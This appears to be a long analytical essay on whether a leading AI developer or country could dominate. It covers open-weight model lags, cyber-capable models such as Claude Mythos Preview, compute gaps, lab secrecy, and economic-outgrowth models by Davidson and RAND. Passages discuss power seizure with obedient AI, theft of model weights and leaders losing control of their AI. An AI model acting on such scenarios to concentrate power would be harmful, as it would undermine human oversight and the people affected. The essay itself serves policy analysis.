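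Rivals can copy an open-weight model without stealing it, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to run and modify. Users can get round the safeguards on their own copies, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). But they usually lack the training data and, for the largest models, the hardware to run them. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer.

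The leader can keep its own weights private, and the strongest models have consistently been closed. It can't stop a company in second or fifth place from publishing its weights. Open release therefore has little effect on the distance between the leader and its nearest rival, but it greatly increases the number of people who have a model not far behind the leader's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

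Followers may stop giving their models away. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term prospects of open models as a question of economics more than ability, because investment depends on revenue. It also says closed companies may keep the advantage of training their models directly on user feedback.

### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, and none had been by 3 December, when it reached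 93 days. Earlier flagships were further behind at release, Kimi K3 by 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

The lag on hacking ability was longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it with an Epoch AI index that covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index in October 2026, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

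One reason for the difference is that Raschka and Barry measured different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in October, and including them might not have helped much, since Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. The lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3, which was about two months old by late October, as level with the top closed models from six to seven months before that date. If Barry counted the same way, the lag at release was nearer four or five months.

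Hacking doesn't always have the longer lag. CAISI found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but matched a Claude model from February 2026 in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag may depend as much on the choice of tests as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found much longer lags on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private ones are probably the better guide.

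| Measurement | Ability and models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General, best open models from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
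| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

All of these compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the leader's nearest rivals are other companies with closed models. Mantell and Stewart report that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. No company had a clear lead among released models.

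### How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead

One model in 2026 did seem to put its developer well ahead. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Without human help, the model could build sophisticated exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

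OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within eleven weeks, at least on some tests. By 23 June its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.5 had only partly caught up. In CAISI results published in July, it solved 70.5 percent of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On ExploitBench, which tests how powerful an exploit a model can build from a known flaw, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent.

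The first open-weight model to come close was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai thought the model capable enough to justify delaying the release of its weights for two weeks of safety work. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, against Mythos 5's 83.8. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 against Mythos 5's 78.0. That put it near the level CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two scores come from different set-ups, but well short of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had by June. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

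GLM-5.2 had scored only 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's test. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and got all its gains from post-training, the training that follows the expensive first stage. If so, Z.ai more than doubled the score in two months without repeating that first stage. A follower apparently can gain an ability that looks out of reach with one more round of post-training.

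Restricting Mythos gave defenders some months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable model, although Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the restriction no longer had any point. The restriction didn't give Anthropic a lasting monopoly, and the company never tried to use the model to hold back its competitors.

### What the leader can hold back

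The Mythos episode also shows that lags based on released models can be misleading. Amazon's Ergo matches a score that Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June, so Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December. If Mythos Preview could have reached the same score on 7 April, the real lag was at least 240 days, and Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This uncertainty also applies to followers, but less strongly, because a company trying to win customers from the leader has more reason to release its best model quickly. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro more than a week before it published the weights.

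Computing power is harder to hide and much harder to copy. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and chip sales to work out which chips Huawei had probably installed. They estimate that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, or eight times as much if the top of the interval is right. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

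National figures, which are more representative than two sites, also show a wide gap. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by renting computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the amount rented in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Foreign governments could cut off that supply in a crisis.

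Chinese companies stay within a few months of the frontier, although they have only about a seventh as much computing power in China as American companies have in the United States. Copying is one likely explanation, because a follower that knows which methods work can skip most of the expensive experiments. Without copying, the shortage of computing power would hold Chinese companies back more, and once AI did the research, a follower with so few chips would keep falling further behind.

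That handicap protects the United States from China much better than it protects one American company from another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all build or rent computing power on an enormous scale. A company could escape competition from the others only if it got far more chips than they did, went through an intelligence explosion before they could react, or had help from a government that merged the companies or shut the others down.

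### Secrecy in an automated laboratory

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that theft and imitation make it hard for any project to get far enough ahead to dominate. They doubt that a single step up in capability would be decisive against a rival one step behind. The leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and it would have to build that lead while followers distilled its models and states tried to steal them. They don't regard this as conclusive, because AI might help companies secure their systems and an intelligence explosion might open up a large lead. Their main reply to the possibility of an intelligence explosion is that it would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. That reply doesn't address the claim about an aligned superintelligence, which assumes that the controller stays in control.

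Kokotajlo replied to the argument from theft and imitation in 2019 by pointing out that people would still leak and spy at human speed, however fast research became. If research were going ten times as fast as today, a secret that took six months to reach a rival would be as out of date as one that took five years to arrive would be now. He has since argued that leaks and spying would also become much rarer, because once AI systems did the research, almost no human would know the important secrets, and a foreign agency couldn't plant a human spy among the researchers. He thinks it would be much easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people, and that a leader further into an intelligence explosion would be harder to hack.

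The argument about speed is strongest when the follower still depends on human researchers. A follower with AI researchers could also copy faster, and it would start with clues from the leader's products that the leader never had. Kokotajlo expects that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a follower six months behind would not yet have AI good enough to do this in time. In a slower explosion, it probably would have such AI in time.

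His point about secrecy seems right about gossip and job changes, but automation would also put everything worth stealing in one place. A spy in the 1940s could carry off part of a bomb design, whereas a thief who copied the weights of an automated researcher would have the leader's entire research staff and need only chips to run it. Leaks might therefore become rarer but far more damaging. The leader would also have to secure its systems before the weights became that valuable, and technicians, guards and senior officials would still need some access afterwards. At the end of 2026, people still set research priorities at the leading companies, so many of them knew secrets they could take elsewhere.

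The lags measured in 2026 are a reasonable guide to the next year or so if companies keep selling their best models soon after building them. They make it hard to believe that a company could turn an ordinary lead into domination under those conditions, although the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The lags are a poor guide to what would happen if a leader stopped selling and publishing, replaced its researchers with AI, and became secure enough to keep out foreign states. Its followers would then have to rely on their own discoveries, and their chances would depend mainly on how many chips they had and how fast the leader was advancing.

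Published lags would give little warning of such a change. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison in December. If every closed company stopped releasing new models after it, the first open-weight model to beat its score would appear to have no lag, even if the companies were running better models in private.

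## Whether the leader's economy could outgrow the rest of the world

The third step of the domination claim is that keeping its AI well ahead of everyone else's would give the leader economic strength no rival can match. Tom Davidson makes the case for this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage just by growing its economy, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He does not consider military force, including the chance that other countries would use it to stop the leader.

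### How the largest economy could pull away

Economic growth in recent history has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate and one starts twice as large, it is still twice as large a century later. Davidson expects growth to speed up after AGI, once machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country today can buy more machines, but it can't buy a larger population. With AGI it could buy more workers too, in the form of chips and robots. The income they earned would buy still more workers, some of whom would develop better technology. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one.

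Davidson illustrates this with an equation for hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and the growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output. Suppose k is 0.02, economy A starts with an output of 2 and economy B with 1, and they share neither goods nor technology. A initially grows at 4 percent a year and B at 2 percent.

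| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 24.75 | 200 | 2.0 | 99% |

A's share of total output rises from two-thirds to 99 percent in under 25 years, although B never stops growing. B follows the same path as A and stays 25 years behind, but those 25 years account for more and more growth, as a lead of a few months does in an intelligence explosion. The equation gives A infinite output in year 25, so the equation must break down before then. How far A pulls ahead depends on how fast growth becomes before something stops it.

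Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, an economy half as large again as its rival is 14 years ahead. If both speed up along the same path until they double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, but he thinks that, at the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds that standard data on American industry imply a doubling roughly every year in a fully automated economy. That would be fast enough for Davidson's argument if the leader started far enough ahead.

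### Half of world output

The example leaves out trade. Countries that trade with one another grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, it would face a bloc three times its size and would fall behind. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output.

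Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take the United States past that point. He cites the precedent of Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to 8:3, the United States would produce a little over 70 percent of world output. China, which now produces about a fifth, would reach two-thirds by the same calculation.

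The precedent is weaker than it looks. Davidson places the eightfold rise in the Industrial Revolution, but his figures start in 1500, when Britain produced about 1 percent of world output, and end in 1900, when it produced about 8 percent. Much of the rise came before the first factories. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share at 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870. A threefold rise like the one from 1700 to 1870 would bring the United States to about half of world output, right at the threshold. Britain also never came close to outgrowing the world. By 1913 its share was falling, while the United States, which had started out by copying British industry, went from under 2 percent in 1820 to 27 percent in 1950. (Immigration and new territory account for a good deal of that.)

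A group of countries could reach half of world output sooner than a single country could. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5 percent. In theory they could stop trading with everyone else and eventually far outgrow them, but their combined economy is only 2 percent larger than the rest of the world's, a lead of eight months at 3 percent growth. If both sides sped up to one doubling a year and the group stayed eight months ahead, it would have only about 60 percent of the total. Reaching 99 percent would require a doubling about every five weeks.

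A bloc that also kept AGI to itself would do better, because the others would start speeding up later. If they got AGI two years after the bloc did, and growth with AGI were one doubling a year, the bloc's share of the world economy would be somewhere above 80 percent. So for a bloc of this size, nearly all of the advantage would come from how long it could keep others from having comparable AI.

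Davidson also considers the objection that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its former level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and it could recover quickly at the growth rates he has in mind. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get terms that preserved its lead.

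A halt in trade would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged only if both sides lost about the same fraction of their output. If the United States had 72 percent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while everyone else lost a tenth of theirs, the United States would end up slightly behind. The smaller side usually suffers more when trade stops, but that might not hold if it had ASML, the chip-equipment maker, and the larger side didn't.

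### Copying and foreign factories

The only objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Copying helped Japan, and later China, grow much faster than the United States for decades.

Sharing technology can remove the advantage of size. If every discovery in the example above spread immediately, A and B would both grow at a rate set by their combined output. Both would start at 6 percent a year and speed up together, and A would keep two-thirds of the total. Davidson's argument therefore depends on technology staying mostly inside the economy that develops it.

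AI companies can hide their models' weights, but robot makers can't stop foreign buyers from taking their robots apart. The leader's technology might also spread because its AI is most useful when combined with other countries' resources. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories as they build new kinds of robots. Those robots and the next generation they built would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German firms might keep most of the profit. A single supplier could charge much more, and might instruct its AI not to help anyone copy its designs. In either case, the German government could tax what the factories produced.

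Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, but that limit would not apply to a German engineer who rented the leader's own AI. So the leader has to choose between selling its AI widely and keeping it at home.

A company would usually choose to sell abroad, because the sale benefits both firms and neither bears the harm to the seller's country when foreigners learn how the technology works. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would therefore have to block many sales that made its own country richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort that many Americans would find repugnant, since it would exclude other democracies and make everyone poorer for a time. He thinks it could happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their export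 controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

The country that led in AI might not also lead in industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. Davidson thinks a state would have to override its own companies to outgrow the world, and an authoritarian state might find that easier.

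Members of a bloc might also hesitate because some of them could later be outgrown in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a common ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. His second reply assumes that the government stays stronger than the people who own the AI.

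Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort or how hard it would be.

### Space, and the case of a single company

A lead based on faster growth might not last, because the leader's growth would slow when it reached the limits of technology, and the others could catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might multiply its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

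If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 90 percent of world output would get 90 percent of the solar system, and its temporary lead would become permanent. A country with 60 percent of output would also get only its share, so it would be no more dominant than before. A modest lead would become overwhelming only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson considers this plausible but doesn't try to settle it, and he notes that other countries might see the danger and refuse to let the leader take more than its share. His argument is better at explaining how dominance might last than how it would begin.

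A single company would find this harder. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which Davidson estimates has about $400 trillion. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots and had nine months before a competitor caught up. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the nine months should start after a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far more capable, and that monthly doubling is more plausible then. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world. Its own government would have to not intervene, and nine months is longer than the leads that companies had over their closest competitors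 in 2026.

### RAND's model

Davidson treats copying as an objection to a simple model of growth. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models copying and self-reinforcing growth in the same equations. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead in AI compounds until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance.

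The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, T, is the difference in how much each unit of labour, human or AI, can produce. The deployment gap, D, is the difference in how far each bloc has put AI to work. The hardware gap, H, is the difference in the physical capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy. (Sytsma's symbols are Δx, Δz and Δh.) Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader's level is about twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is about a hundred times the follower's.

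The technology and deployment gaps change each year as follows:

Change in T = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

Change in D = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

- φ and ξ are the leader's head starts in technology and deployment. They come from outside the model and fade after 3 to 24 months.
- λ₁ is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If λ₁ is negative, the follower tends to catch up, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster still, as in an intelligence explosion.
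- β is learning by doing, or how much the leader's technology improves because it uses more AI. The leader learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses the smaller of D and H.
- ρ is how much better technology helps the leader deploy more AI.
- λ₂ is the effect of the deployment gap on its own growth. Sytsma always makes it negative, because followers imitate and markets fill up.
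- τ is the strength of the hardware bottleneck, which slows deployment only when D is larger than H.

In a third equation, the leader can spend its extra income on hardware. The income gap in the model is the gap in output per person, which grows with technology, deployment and accumulated capital.

Once the head starts have faded, the gaps either shrink to nothing or grow without limit. If hardware is plentiful, they grow when

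λ₁ + λ₂ > 0, or βρ > λ₁λ₂

The first condition means that the technology gap reinforces itself more strongly than the deployment gap shrinks. The left side of the second condition is the feedback loop in which deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment, and the right side is the two tendencies to catch up. If the feedback loop is stronger, the lead grows even though each gap would close if the other were absent.

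For example, if λ₁ is −0.14 and λ₂ is −0.2, then λ₁λ₂ is 0.028. The lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, because βρ is then only 0.01. If both are 0.2, βρ is 0.04 and the lead grows, but the gaps eventually widen by only about 3 percent a year, so a lead that is self-reinforcing in Sytsma's sense can still stay small for decades.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can benefit from another feedback loop. It spends its income on hardware, which lets it deploy more AI. Deployment improves its technology, and better technology raises its income. A chip shortage can then protect its lead, because it can afford more chips than its rivals.

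### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time and drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the rest. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Sytsma counts a hundredfold gap in income as an extreme outcome. At that gap, if the blocs had equal populations, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

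| Head start and investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The lead fades in 20 to 24 percent of runs whatever the head start, because the head start makes the gaps larger to begin with but doesn't affect whether they then shrink or grow. There is little domination in the middle group of runs, where the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years.

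Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λ₁. Another 80 reached it mainly through reinvestment in hardware, and two through learning from deployment alone. In Sytsma's shorter account of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology, although some runs took only three. Without it, the median was about 14.5 years.

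### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, five-eighths of which is above zero. Because λ₂ is always negative, any positive λ₁ makes the lead grow. The choice of range therefore ensured that the lead would reinforce itself in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. A different range would have given different shares. Sytsma presents the results as a map of what could happen under different assumptions, not as a forecast.

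About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of those with a negative λ₁. Someone who accepts the rest of the model would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent if they think there is a 10 percent chance that λ₁ is positive, and at about 42 percent if they think there is a 50 percent chance. The estimate depends mostly on what the model's user already believes about an intelligence explosion.

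Both ends of the range are open to question. Sytsma based the top end on Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for software efficiency, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumed that automating research would make this growth four times as fast for the leader alone, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumed that half of the progress would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after others copied its advances. That gives 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5.

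The result, however, is the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas λ₁ measures how much an existing gap adds to that speed. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower automates its own research a few months later, most of the difference in speed disappears.

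Even the fastest copying that Sytsma simulated, a λ₁ of −0.30, may be too slow. It halves the technology gap in a little over two years, and he based it on how quickly ordinary research loses its value. In 2026 the best open-weight AI models were typically several months behind the best closed ones. If a follower would close half the gap in three months once the leader stopped improving, λ₁ would be about −2.8, far below anything Sytsma tried. That figure is too extreme for his purpose, because the technology of a whole economy surely spreads more slowly than AI models do, but his fastest rate is still slow by the standards of the AI industry.

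Sytsma also kept every parameter constant for 20 years, which produces absurd numbers when λ₁ is positive. If λ₁ is 0.25, the leader's technology starts out 65 percent better, and all other terms are ignored, the leader's technology is about 440 times as good as the follower's after ten years and about 10³² times as good after twenty. Something would have to weaken the feedback long before then, and nobody knows whether that would happen before or after the gap reached a hundredfold. Sytsma points out that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, a runaway lead would become very large but finite.

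In the model, AI is also a perfect substitute for human labour, so no task requires people and more AI always means more effective labour. Sytsma found that if people remain necessary for some tasks, additional AI contributes less and the loops that run through deployment are weaker, but this effect disappears as AI takes over most of the work. Imperfect substitution could therefore delay a decisive advantage without ruling it out. The model has only one kind of good, so a missing component can't hold up production. It also has no explicit trade, so the use of American AI in a German factory, which is central to Davidson's doubts, appears only as part of the rates at which the gaps close.

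### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once it was behind. He restarted each extreme run from the point where the leader's income reached five times the follower's, and changed the parameters to represent two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

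| Policy at a fivefold income gap | Extreme outcomes prevented, λ₁ positive | Extreme outcomes prevented, λ₁ negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial almost always works if the leader's advantage comes from accumulated hardware, but rarely in an intelligence explosion. When it failed to prevent a hundredfold gap in an explosion, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. The contrast partly reflects how Sytsma defined the policies. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, and λ₁ can be as high as 0.50, so in most explosions technology keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that stopped the leader's automated research would do far more. The results without an explosion also come from only about 80 runs.

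Acting earlier helps, particularly in an explosion, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if the follower began soon enough. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but that isn't true in all of his results. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevented three times as many extreme outcomes as weak denial.

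It is harder to say who could carry out such a policy. The American controls on chip exports to China are similar, but there the country with more computing power imposed them on the one with less. A follower could impose such controls on the leader only if it, or a friendly country, controlled something the leader needed. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold ASML's machines from the United States, but most countries control nothing comparable.

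### Wealth, intent and power

Davidson and Sytsma disagree about whether the leader could outgrow the rest of the world without trying to dominate it. In Davidson's account, a country that only tried to get rich would trade away much of its lead, so the leader could outgrow the world only by deliberately withholding technology. In Sytsma's model, the leader can do so without such a plan, because the rate at which technology spreads is fixed in advance and may be too low to prevent it. Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage a "structural capacity for dominance" and treats the political intent to use it as a separate matter.

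Davidson's version complicates the domination claim because the more a controller relied on economic growth, the longer it would have to maintain a visible policy of exclusion, which its own companies and trading partners would have reasons to resist. An intelligence explosion would shorten that period, so this is another way the third step depends on the first.

Even a hundredfold economic gap would not by itself amount to domination. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't imply the power to compel anyone by force, and his model contains no armies, alliances or third countries. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, and the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

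## How physical limits and slow adoption delay the use of superintelligence

An intelligence explosion could take place entirely inside data centres. The leading country would then have a superintelligence, but still only the factories, power stations and machine tools it had a few months earlier. RAND's growth model includes one resulting delay, a shortage of hardware that slows the leader's use of AI. This and other delays could together last longer than the leader's head start.

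Some tasks take time however well anyone plans them, because experiments have to run, concrete has to harden and cells divide at their own rate. Other work has to wait for scarce chips, energy, materials or machines. Organisations and regulators also take time to change how they work, even when the technology is ready and they can afford it.

### Bottlenecks

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much once every plane has one. Superintelligence would make thinking plentiful, so a project's speed would depend on the supply of whatever else it needed.

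The same thing happens when the stages of a project have to follow one another. Suppose that developing a new drone takes 100 weeks, of which engineers spend 90 on design and analysis and 10 on building and testing prototypes. A superintelligence does the 90 weeks of design instantly. The project still takes 10 weeks, so it is only ten times as fast, even though 90 percent of the process now takes no time at all. In general,

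Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI does that part.

Bottlenecks also narrow the gap between a leader and a follower. If the leader's AI designs drones 1,000 times as fast as people and the follower's AI only 10 times as fast, the leader needs a little over 10 weeks for the whole project and the follower needs 19, which is less than twice as long even though the leader's AI designs 100 times as fast.

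However, if better simulations let the leader skip half the prototype tests, the project would take five weeks. With enough workshops, the leader could also develop a thousand different drones at the same time and have them all after ten weeks.

People can also move to the work that AI can't do, in factories as in AI research. Binder calculates that if humans still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Moving people deals with a shortage of labour but doesn't shorten waits, since concrete takes just as long to harden however quickly the design is finished.

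### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Amodei suggests asking of any task how much being smarter helps, and how soon, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He finds it equally implausible that they would transform the world within days and that they would add very little.

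He lists five things that would hold them back. Processes in the outside world take time, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can plan the next. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists can't choose between their theories without results from a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and people's habits get in the way, as they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, physics sets limits, for example on how densely engineers can pack computation.

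The human limits would constrain some controllers much less than others. Amodei says an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, but he includes good behaviour in his meaning of "aligned". A system that reliably did what its controller intended would skip a safety trial if told to. A dictator who wanted a new weapon could ignore some of the rules that slow down a company with a new medicine, but would still have to wait for the weapon's parts to be made.

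Amodei also expects that intelligence will eventually make it possible to get round many of the limits. He thinks important biological discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. CRISPR gene editing, for example, was delayed more by the lack of an idea than by a lack of equipment. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

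A discovery can take years to put into use. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. He also thinks that a surprising number of tasks resemble long-range weather forecasting, in which chaos limits accuracy and people are already close to the limit. He and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the newsletter, predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, a superintelligence might not be much better than a good intelligence service at predicting what a rival government would do.

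### Factories, electricity and memory chips

A new chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre takes between 15 months and 5.5 years. If a company with a three-month lead started building a data centre on the day it got superintelligence, its closest rival would have had superintelligence for at least a year by the time the data centre opened.

Superintelligent planners could probably shorten construction times, especially where builders are waiting for a permit, a design change or a late delivery. They could do less to speed up the building work itself until they had better machines.

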